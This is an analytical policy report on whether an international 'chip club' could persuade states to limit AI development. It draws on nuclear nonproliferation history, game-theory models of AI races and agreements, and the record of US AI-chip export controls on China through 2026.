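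Chiang died within days of Chang's flight, and his successor, Lee Teng-hui, quickly accepted an American demand to shut the research reactor permanently. Albright and Stricker's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* describes this as the end of an effort that American pressure had previously only limited.

The United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan eight years before Taiwan gave up its weapons work in 1988, so a formal guarantee cannot explain the decision. Taiwan still hoped for American help in a war with China, and a bomb programme would have put that at risk, along with reactor fuel, arms and access to the American export market. The United States had so many ways to punish Taiwan that it is impossible to say which one mattered most. The pressure also worked only when Washington knew what Taiwan was doing. An AI club would have the same problem with hidden training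 runs, and it might not have an informant like Chang Hsien-yi, the nuclear scientist who told the CIA about Taiwan's programme.

### Willingness and opportunity

Monteiro and Debs explain these cases in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* by arguing that any state gets nuclear weapons only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. A state is willing if it faces a grave threat and no ally offers reliable protection against it. It has the opportunity if its own conventional forces or an ally's protection can deter enemies from attacking before the bomb is ready. Other political scientists had used "opportunity" to mean the technical ability to build a weapon, which this definition does not require.

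An ally thus makes a bomb both less necessary and safer to build. South Korea was willing to build one because Park doubted the American commitment. But if the Americans had left in anger, he would have had to finish the weapon alone, with North Korea, China and the Soviet Union all wanting to stop him. Taiwan's position was worse, as it had no hope of holding off China for years by itself. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) uses this reasoning to explain why so few countries have built the bomb.

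The theory's weakness is that it is hard to say in advance how much protection counts as reliable. South Korea had a defence treaty and about 40,000 American troops, yet Park started a weapons programme, and one can always conclude afterwards that he did not trust this protection enough. Debs and Monteiro also attribute proliferation to security alone, whereas Hayes and Moon think Park wanted the bomb mostly for political and symbolic reasons. If Hayes and Moon are right, American protection would have done less to satisfy him, and the withheld supplies explain more of why the programme ended.

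### How protection changes the participation condition

In the invented example from the first part of the report, a state's stake of 1,000 is made up of 900 from fear of a rival and 100 from other motives, and the club's inputs are worth 60 more to the state than its substitutes. Suppose an ally offers protection that removes part of the fear. The effect depends on whether the state would lose that protection by staying out of the club.

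| Share of the fear that protection removes | Break-even chance if the ally protects the state either way | Break-even chance if the ally protects it only inside the club |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% |
| One-fifth | 7% | 24% |
| Four-fifths | 21% | 78% |

If the state can count on good protection whether or not it joins, its stake falls from 1,000 to 280, and the inputs, worth 60, are enough to make it join unless its chance of success exceeds 21%. Without any protection, doubling the value of the inputs would raise the break-even chance only from 6% to 12%. If the state would also lose the protection by staying out, the penalty grows by 720, the value of the protection, and the state joins unless it is almost sure of success.

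A threat to withdraw protection may also make the protected state doubt that protection. State Department officials wondered in 1975 whether Kissinger was hesitating because he feared putting too much pressure on "an already uncertain ally". In the example, suppose the threat reduces the share of the state's fear that protection removes from four-fifths to one-fifth. The break-even chance is then 24%, barely better than the 21% for unconditional protection, so the protector gains little and has frightened its ally.

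Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council staff pointed out that summer that the United States could not provide the long-term nuclear guarantee South Korea felt it needed. They warned that South Korea's reasons for wanting a bomb would remain even if Washington stopped the French deal. Carter's withdrawal order soon gave Park further reason to doubt American protection.

### Why sanctions look less successful than they are

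In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that American sanctions have failed to stop weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting one. He reasons that governments consider the likely punishment beforehand, and those that depend heavily on the United States decide against a bomb, so Washington never has to punish them. The states that go ahead are mostly those with little to lose. In his view, a list of cases like India and Pakistan, where sanctions did not stop either programme, therefore makes such penalties look less effective than they are.

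Suppose ten governments would build a bomb if nobody objected, and the threat of sanctions deters seven. The other three go ahead and continue even after sanctions are imposed. Someone who studied only the imposed sanctions would find that all three had failed, even though the threat had stopped seven of the ten programmes.

Miller combines statistics on sanctions and nuclear programmes around the world with a history of American policy and a study of Pakistan. His test uses the change in American law in the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible by requiring that aid be cut off to countries that imported sensitive nuclear technology. If the threat works as he claims, dependence on the United States should make states less likely to seek weapons from then on. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), finds that dependent states have been less likely to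 pursue weapons since that change, and that this largely accounts for the fall in the number of new programmes. Nearly a dozen countries began a programme between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple afterwards, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

South Korea and Taiwan had already started weapons work, so on this argument the threat should have come too late. Miller's thesis makes an exception for dependent states that underestimated the likelihood of sanctions. This fits South Korea well, since its officials thought until December 1975 that Washington was bluffing. It fits Taiwan in the 1980s less well, because the Americans had already confronted Taiwan three times. Perhaps by then Taiwan underestimated the chance of being caught.

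The main objection to Miller's argument is that a deterred programme leaves little evidence. In the invented example, all seven governments would otherwise have built a bomb, but nobody knows how many of the real ones would have. The drop in new programmes also coincided with stricter export rules and the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 1980 many of the states with the strongest motives had already built a bomb or given up, so there were fewer left to deter.

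A bigger difficulty for a chip club is that Miller counts both economic and security dependence as vulnerability to sanctions. The countries that traded most with the United States were often the ones it defended, so their restraint could reflect trust in its protection as well as fear of its sanctions. Statistics about these countries can show that dependence matters, but not that a supplier offering no protection would have the same influence.

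Reviewers in an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book found his evidence on sanctions convincing, but one doubted whether Congress would keep enforcing such a policy when partisanship is strong and presidents are tempted to abandon their predecessors' commitments. In 2019 Miller recommended that governments make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful once a state agrees to limits. A government that expects to remain under sanctions whatever it does has no reason to accept limits.

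### Why allies give in more often than enemies

In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that sanctions work best against friendly countries, although governments use them mostly against hostile ones. A government that expects future conflict with the country making the demand worries that any concession will strengthen an enemy and invite further demands, so it will bear a large loss rather than concede. An ally has less to fear from conceding, so a smaller threat is enough. But governments dislike threatening their allies and do so only when they care a lot about the issue.

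Drezner supports this with a game-theory model, statistics on past sanctions, and case studies that include both Koreas. The United States got South Korea to drop its plant by threatening to block a loan and making a vague offer of help. In 1994, the United States had to promise North Korea two power reactors and a yearly supply of fuel oil to get it to freeze its plutonium production, and that deal collapsed within a decade.

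Pakistan is a difficult case for the theory. It was formally an American ally when it started its programme, but the expected conflict that mattered was with India. A state on excellent terms with the club's leader may still refuse to join because its neighbour will not.

There are two other reasons for caution. Allies usually trade more with each other, so they may give in because they have more to lose, not because they expect friendlier relations. Governments also choose which allies to threaten, and if they do so only when they expect to win, threats against allies will succeed more often than random ones would.

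Drezner also counts concessions without asking how long they last, and the Taiwanese case suggests that duration matters. Chiang conceded quickly in 1976, as Drezner would expect of an ally, but his scientists continued the weapons work for another eleven years.

### A club that offers chips but no protection

A chip club would give its members V and the benefit of any restraint the other members accepted. The United States gave South Korea and Taiwan both, and also protected them from the enemies they feared. The closest nuclear equivalent to a club without protection is the offer that India and Pakistan refused.

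The easiest countries to recruit to the club would be those that the leading chip suppliers already defend, such as Japan, South Korea and most of Europe. They might accept the limits partly to keep that defence, so their membership would be weak evidence that access to chips had persuaded them. The hardest to recruit would be countries with a powerful rival and no protector, which are also the most likely to want an unrestricted programme.

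To add protection, the club would have to decide what it was protecting members against. Under a nuclear guarantee, the protector promises to retaliate after an attack, and everyone can see when an attack has happened. A rival with superior AI could win markets, steal secrets or gradually gain a military advantage without the protector ever clearly having to act. The club could share defensive tools and promise help against cyberattacks, and a military alliance could cover attacks that AI made possible. These measures would reduce members' fear of a sudden attack more than their fear of falling behind.

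A guarantee like the nuclear one would also require the protector to keep frontier AI for itself. South Korea worried that the United States would leave, but did not expect it to conquer the country. A member of an AI club might worry that its protector will use frontier AI to dominate it economically, and more protection would increase its dependence on that country. Several protectors acting together would be more reassuring, since a member could turn to the others if one abused its position.

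The limit also required unusually little sacrifice from South Korea. It gave up one small plant but kept its reactors, which could generate electricity just as well with fuel made from fresh uranium as with fuel made from recovered plutonium. The Americans also offered help with a different part of the fuel business. An AI club would come closest to this arrangement if members could buy access to nearly all of a frontier model's capabilities without training one. Foreigners lost that access overnight under the American order of June 2026, and a government that remembered this would want a binding supply contract before giving up its own programme.

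## Game-theory models of a bargain between rivals in an AI race

In a race between two states, a state's chance of getting frontier AI outside a club and how much it gains from its rival's restraint both depend on how close the rivals are. Several formal models cover this relationship, and in most of them a deal is hardest to reach when the rivals are nearly level. The models differ on what happens when one is far ahead, which matters for a chip club because denying chips to a rival puts it further behind.

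### A leader that shares and a laggard that holds back

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines whether the leading state in an AI race could get the trailing state to stop racing by sharing some of its own discoveries. The paper is a draft marked as preliminary. GovAI's *International institutions and agreements* lists it as a journal article without naming a journal, and no published version seems to exist, so its results have probably not passed peer review.

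Both states start with a stock of AI knowledge, and the leader's is larger by G discoveries. The game then repeats the same steps in every period:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν and causes an accident with probability φ. An accident costs both states λ, whoever caused it.
3. Each discovery that pushes the frontier forward has a probability θ of producing transformative AI, which ends the race. Nobody knows beforehand how many discoveries it will take.
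4. If the race goes on, the leader decides how much of its extra knowledge to give the laggard.

States also benefit from discoveries before either reaches transformative AI. Each state receives α/2 per period for a discovery that both have, while the leader receives α per period for one that only it has. The first state to reach transformative AI receives τ in every later period, and the other loses κ.

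In the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the laggard stays G discoveries behind. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does any research, both sides return permanently to racing. The leader is guaranteed to win, the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without having to develop it, and both have fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

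The laggard also agrees to lose the race, while the leader accepts no limits. In this respect, the bargain resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would leave fewer competitors in the race to transformative AI but would not stop the race.

### Why the gap can be too small or too large

In Stafford and Trager's model, a state far enough behind gives up if ordinary AI discoveries are worth little, an outcome they call the Hopeless Laggard effect. If those discoveries are valuable, the laggard keeps researching for their sake, even with almost no hope of finishing first.

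Their main example uses ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9 and an expected loss from accidents of 0.25 a period. States value each period at 95% of the one before. A discovery brings the laggard 0.45 a period for ever, which is worth about 8.6 today. A 40% chance of that is worth 3.4, more than the 1.25 the laggard gives up for a period of research, including its own losses from accidents. The leader therefore can't simply wait for the laggard to drop out.

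In this example, winning has a payoff of 1 per period and losing has a payoff of −4. The chances of winning in the table follow from these numbers, assuming both states race to the end.

| Laggard's distance behind | Its chance of winning a race | Does the laggard accept the bargain? | Does the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | Yes | No |
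| 5 discoveries | 8% | Yes | No |

The bargain works only when the gap between the leader and the laggard is two. With a gap of one, the laggard's chance of winning is too good to give up. With a gap of three, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself and take the small risk of losing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and they find it when discoveries come quickly, each has a low chance of being the decisive one, ordinary AI is moderately valuable, and the stakes of transformative AI are high.

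The bargain needs high stakes because they make the leader more afraid of losing. This is surprising, since a bigger prize would seem to make a race harder to avoid. When the cost of losing falls from 4 to 1 in the example, the laggard will accept the bargain but the leader won't offer it, whatever the distance, so the race goes ahead. A very valuable prize can thus make a leader more generous, as long as it still fears losing to a rival.

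If ordinary AI is valuable enough, a deal fails whatever the gap between the leader and the laggard, because both sides want exclusive discoveries too much to keep it. Severe accidents make a deal easier to sustain. The leader may then share even with a laggard that has no chance of catching up, to stop it from experimenting.

Denying chips to the laggard would widen the gap, making the laggard more willing to accept the bargain and the leader less willing to offer it. If denial widened the gap from two to five, the leader would gain little from the bargain. Chip controls may therefore remove the controlling state's reason to offer terms, even if they weaken its rival enough to want them.

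### Why sharing can hold where payments fail

The leader could also pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A single payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway, and no court could make it pay the money back.

The problem with regular payments is that the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard stands still, so the gap grows. At some point the laggard could no longer catch up, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. The laggard would foresee this and resume racing shortly before that point. The leader would foresee that too and stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so there is no first payment that both sides would want.

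Sharing knowledge keeps the gap between the rivals from growing. The laggard is therefore as able to race in the fiftieth period as in the first, and the threat of a race deters the leader from breaking the bargain.

In Stafford and Trager's calculations, payments can sustain a bargain for some values, including some where sharing fails. Payments tend to work when discoveries come slowly, because the leader will then stop paying too far in the future to matter. Sharing works better when discoveries are frequent but transformative AI is still a long way off.

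### When a state enters an agreement that binds both sides

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider an agreement that also limits the leader. They propose AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove what a chip has been used for or block forbidden uses. In an appendix, they examine whether two rival blocs would keep an agreement that relied on such chips.

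Life under the agreement, with the present balance of power intact, is worth 1 to each side. Three other quantities matter:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race safely, compared with that 1.
- P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for everyone.
- P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins the race if it defects first.

Losing the race is worth zero, and so is catastrophe. Defecting is therefore worth U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), and a state keeps the agreement if

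U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

The decision to enter works the same way, except that a state already ahead starts with a higher chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W), a compromise between the values for states that always want more territory and resources and states that mostly want to keep what they have. They suggest at least 0.1 for P(doom), partly because the median respondent in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5% or more.

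For two evenly matched states, the product is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675. This is below 1, so both join. A leader with an 80% chance of winning gets 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 and stays out. Aarne and Petrie write that such a leader may still join for plausible values. This is true if it puts P(doom) at 0.2 instead of 0.1, which lowers its product to 0.96. The leader joins once P(doom) is above about 0.17.

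The next table gives the risk of catastrophe above which a state joins, calculated from the same inequality.

| Value of winning, U(W) | Leader with an 80% chance | Evenly matched state | Laggard with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17% | Joins at any risk | Joins at any risk |
| 3 | 58% | 33% | Joins at any risk |
| 10 | 88% | 80% | 50% |

A state that is certain to win joins only if P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W). Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U(W), apparently by mistake. If U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, but their printed formula gives 67%.

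The bottom row describes a government that thinks AI will decide who dominates the world. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a government should fear the race most, because a technology that offers decisive military advantage also makes great-power war and loss of control much more likely. If they are right, P(doom) rises with U(W). But to keep the leader in the agreement as U(W) goes from 1.5 to 10, the leader's estimate of P(doom) would have to rise from 17% to 88%. Few governments believe the risk is close to that high.

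Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also overstates the agreement's stability. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing would still leave the 80% leader with more than a quarter of what it has now, it again refuses the agreement at a P(doom) of 0.2.

### Whether the leader or the laggard refuses

In Aarne and Petrie's model, the leader is harder to persuade than the laggard. This is a problem for a chip club, because the leader in AI usually also controls the chips, so nobody can penalise it by withholding them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions instead. With the model's original values, the 80% leader would join if concessions raised the agreement's worth to it from 1 to a little over 1.08.

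*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), finds a situation in which the laggard refuses to pause. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of disaster. There are four kinds of outcome, depending mainly on the gap between the states and on how bad they think losing control of the technology would be.

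- If both fear loss of control enough, both pause.
- If they fear it less, both race. This is the usual result when the two are nearly level.
- In between, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause as well.
- Sometimes the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the leader's caution gives it an opening.

Denying access to chips could help most in the last case, where the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking a cautious leader. Losing access would reduce that chance, and nobody has to force the leader, which has already chosen restraint for its own reasons. If instead the laggard is willing to accept limits and the leader refuses, the laggard needs something it can offer or withhold, and it seldom controls the supply of chips.

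### Why decisive races are more dangerous

How much a small lead matters also varies. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call a race decisive if a slightly better performance makes victory much more likely. Each state in their model has a given research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its performance is its capability minus its safety. A state's chance of winning follows the formula

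e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where k₁ is its own performance, k₂ is its rival's, and m measures decisiveness. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 10, and 99% when m is 50.

The winner then uses the technology, and the winner's safety level is the probability that this goes well. If it goes badly, both states suffer the disaster. When the race is mostly luck, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances, so the state has little reason to take the risk, but in a decisive race, cutting corners slightly can turn a loss into a win.

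Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states don't know their rivals' capabilities, the risk of disaster always rises with decisiveness (unless the risk is zero). When states do know, they prove a result only for the two extremes, that a perfectly decisive race is riskier than one decided by luck, so they call decisive races "usually" more dangerous.

The leader's safety level also depends on how far ahead it is in capability. In a perfectly decisive race where both states' capabilities are known, the leader's safety level, up to a maximum of full safety, equals the capability gap divided by the states' enmity, which runs from 0 to 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 takes every precaution, one ahead by 0.45 accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one ahead by 0.09 accepts a 90% chance.

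The early work on the atomic bomb gives some support to the idea. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, Soviet and German physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were far more certain that a bomb was possible, and they focused on speed. The United States had also entered the war by then, which may also explain the change.

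A more decisive race can make a state more or less willing to join a club. It is more dangerous, so the rival's restraint is worth more. But it also makes a clear leader surer of winning. Under Aarne and Petrie's inequality, a leader with an 80% chance of winning joins only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above 17%, and a leader with a 95% chance joins only if it puts the risk above 30%. A clear leader can also be careful and still expect to win, so it may think that its own race is fairly safe.

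Inspections also become riskier as a race becomes more decisive. When a race is not very decisive, states behave more safely on average if they know each other's capabilities, because many of them find that they are far apart. In a very decisive race between bitter rivals, this knowledge makes states behave less safely, because two that discover they are level will both abandon precautions. A club whose inspectors revealed how close its members' capabilities were, without effectively limiting what they could build, might therefore make the race more dangerous.

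### What the models leave out

These models are hard to test against history. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The models' weakest assumptions can still be identified.

These models leave out domestic politics by treating each state as a single player that knows what it wants. Stafford and Trager count research by private companies as the state's own, but real companies can lobby against sharing their discoveries or stopping their research. The threat to race forever if the other side cheats must also survive changes of government, and the Diffusion Rule did not survive one.

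In Roussel and colleagues' model, uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because neither side is confident that racing to build it would succeed. In Stafford and Trager's model, states are uncertain about when transformative AI will arrive, but they share the same estimate, which never changes because the next discovery is as likely to be the decisive one after a hundred discoveries as after one. If researchers could tell that transformative AI was getting close, the leader would stop sharing once the laggard had too little time to catch up. The laggard would expect this, so the bargain would unravel in the same way as the payments do.

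Two states may also disagree about how soon transformative AI will arrive. If the laggard expects it in thirty years and the leader in three, the laggard will readily give up the race, but it may change its mind after the first dramatic result.

In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard's loss is a fixed number, but in reality it depends on how the winner behaves. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and tries to convince its rival that it would not use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty, hoping to avoid a preventive attack. If the rival believed such a promise, it would lose less by holding back, and the bargain might work between rivals that are otherwise too close. The promise is hard to make believable because a state that planned to exploit its victory would make the same one.

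A third state could spoil an agreement even if, as Roussel and colleagues argue in defending a two-player model, two states have most of the computing power and talent. In Aarne and Petrie's model, if three states have 60%, 20% and 20% chances of winning the race, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81 to the first, so it would join an agreement worth 1. If one of the others stays out, the agreement is worth at most 0.8, because the outsider may win, and the first state will also refuse.

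Stafford and Trager test a version of the bargain in which the laggard can do research in secret. For some parameter values, the leader expects the laggard to cheat and refuses to share anything. For others, the bargain holds without inspections, for instance when accidents are likely or damaging, because an accident would also reveal the secret research. In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the deal requires it to share one discovery at fixed intervals. This deal can also hold, but a run of bad luck may leave an honest leader with nothing new to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

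An agreement may fail over time even if inspections work at first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries that pause frontier development while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. As the follower's compute grows, a secret project could reach the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other country less time to discover it and respond. In Gan's example, such a project would take 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.7 months two years later. The agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring once the project would take less than 6.9 months, which happens about 19 months into the pause. Halving that cost extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for real countries, and they count only the money spent on monitoring, not the military secrets that inspectors might learn.

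### Paying in chips instead of knowledge

A club that offers chips rather than discoveries changes the bargain, because a discovery can't be taken back once it is shared. If a deal to share discoveries collapses, the laggard keeps everything it has learned and can resume the race from there. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that denial has a similar limit, since chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

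Access to chips or models in another country's data centres is at the other extreme, because the supplier can end it overnight. After the American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models, international access to the more widely used one returned only on 1 July, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A laggard given rented access is in much the same position as one given cash. It learns little that would help it race, and the leader pulls further ahead until it can stop supplying the laggard without fear.

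A supplier cannot easily recall chips it has already delivered, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls do not themselves provide a way to verify how a buyer uses chips after the sale. The laggard could use these chips to restart a frontier programme, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal. But this threat fades quickly. If the compute in leading systems doubles every six months, a stockpile that matches the frontier today is a quarter of it after a year and a sixteenth after two. To keep pace, the laggard needs regular deliveries, which the leader controls.

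Chips are therefore better than knowledge at binding the laggard but worse at binding the leader. A laggard caught training a forbidden model would immediately lose its next shipment and its remote access. If the leader broke its promises, or demanded new concessions in return for the next shipment, the laggard could do little to retaliate. A sensible laggard would ask for more chips at the outset to make up for this risk.

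If the leader sends more chips, the laggard can also use them to cheat. In Gan's example, a laggard six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Doubling the cost of monitoring is enough to rule out an agreement in that example. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares older discoveries, which leaves the gap unchanged. Chips can shrink the gap, and they don't come with the tested designs that make the laggard's own work safer.

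Chips that enforce the rules themselves would reduce this danger. Under one of Aarne and Petrie's schemes, each chip needs updated rules at regular intervals, perhaps monthly at first, and locks down if no valid update arrives. Whoever signs the updates can therefore disable the chips after delivery, which would frighten a laggard if only its rival could sign.

Aarne and Petrie consider requiring all the major states to approve any change to the rules, while letting any one of them extend the existing rules if the others refuse to sign. This would stop a single state from holding everyone's chips hostage, but a state could secretly extend the old, looser rules for its own data centres after agreeing to tighter ones. They also consider a permanent fallback setting that would allow most ordinary uses but block AI research, though they expect this to be very difficult technically in early versions.

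The fallback would do much to solve the leader's credibility problem, because a laggard could join knowing that its hospitals and factories would keep running whatever its rival did later. But it would also make the club's penalty much weaker, because a member that broke the rules could keep its ordinary services running on the chips it already had.

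## China, which has faced American chip controls since 2022

The bargains in the game-theory models work only if the rival wants what the leader can supply. The United States has refused to sell its best AI chips to China, its closest competitor in frontier AI, since October 2022. China's response is therefore the best evidence of how such a rival behaves when it is denied them. China endured the loss, and when the United States offered better chips, China let in only a small part of them. But nobody had asked China to limit its AI in return, so its response is weaker evidence of how it would react to a club that offered chips in exchange for limits.

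### What the United States denied

The October 2022 rules required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment to make advanced chips, and officials would normally refuse one. The rules covered chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for computing power and one for how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, reduced the data exchange speed and legally sold China the slower versions. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. Washington tightened the rules after Nvidia began these sales, and later relaxed some of them.

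| Date | Change in American rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the top AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | New thresholds that also catch Nvidia's slowed-down chips |
| December 2024 | Controls on the fast memory that AI chips need, and on more equipment |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rules |
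| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 applications replaces presumed refusal |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips going to foreign data centres that serve Chinese firms, and for advanced chips that foreign factories make for Chinese designers |

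Nvidia's H200 chip dates from March 2024. Phillips-Robins (2025) estimates in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that it is about 30% more powerful than the best Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C. Trump never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell China the next generation, Blackwell, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Within days of the November 2026 rules, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, warned that the rules would set back companies across China.

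### Why nearly 900,000 approvals produced few deliveries

On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that are normally secret. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover Nvidia's H200 and a similar chip from AMD. Yet in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had told the committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

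Both statements can be true, because a licence only permits a sale. The seller still has to ship the chips, and the Chinese government has to let them in. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). About ten Chinese firms had American permission by May, but none had received a chip. The published records list the large orders from Alibaba, Tencent and others as approved but "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

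Shipments grew after Kessler spoke. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips of the H200's generation in the three months to 25 October, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. At Forkast's price of roughly $27,000 per H200, that would be about 90,000 chips. But most H200s did not reach the mainland. By early November about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

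These figures are not fully consistent, because at the same price the Hong Kong stock would be worth $16 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Kessler's July statement also covered Hong Kong, so nearly all of the stock must have arrived afterwards. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of these chips as sold, or the estimate of the stock, which came from two unnamed people, is too high. Even so, probably only some tens of thousands of the approved chips had openly reached the mainland.

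On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped the shipments. It gave no reason.

### How Beijing responded

China had been trying to build its own chip industry long before the controls, and it spent more once they began. In May 2024 the government set up the third round of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were also requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers.

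Beijing then discouraged firms from buying even the American chips that Washington allowed them to buy. After Washington again allowed H20 sales in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained hidden ways to track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that the chip did. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. Two months later Reuters reported that officials had ordered new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

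Beijing created its own licensing system for the H200. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case, and required each company to keep most of the chips the US allowed it to buy outside the mainland. Officials had told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training models and should run finished models on Chinese chips, according to a July report by The Information, cited by CNA. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

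Chinese companies wanted far more. Forkast reports that they ordered over two million H200s, worth more than $50 billion, after the January rule. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, according to CNA. That was three times the price a year earlier, even though Washington had since legalised the chip's sale to China.

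### Whether China prefers self-reliance to access

Beijing held back more computing power by keeping the chips out than Huawei, China's leading chip designer, planned to add with its best chip in 2026. By Phillips-Robins's comparison, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are equivalent to about 780,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026.

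Beijing admitted some of the American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and let companies use others abroad, so self-reliance is not its only concern. Phillips-Robins notes that Beijing had been asking Washington for these chips for years. The Chinese government seems to allow American chips where they are hardest to replace and to reserve the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers.

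The terms of the American offer gave China good reason to do so. The Trump administration argued that Nvidia would take customers from Chinese chipmakers, depriving them of the money and experience they needed to improve. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Washington could also end the supply at any time. Phillips-Robins points out that officials can revoke a licence "with the stroke of a pen", and the H20 went from legal to banned and back within about three months in 2025.

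In terms of the participation condition, buying the chips would have increased China's benefit from AI immediately but slowed the growth of s, the share that China can replace by itself. Companies buy whichever chip suits them best this year and have no reason to consider the second effect, so their orders overstate what the chips are worth to the Chinese government. An AI club that promised chips as a reward would face the same problem, and would have to persuade Beijing that it would keep supplying them.

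Beijing may also have been holding out for Blackwell chips or chipmaking equipment, neither of which Washington had offered. Its fear of hidden controls may also have been sincere. Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify where their chips are, and Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that Nvidia has already built software that can show which country a chip is in. Chips that enforce an agreement, as Aarne and Petrie propose, would need far more intrusive features than location checks.

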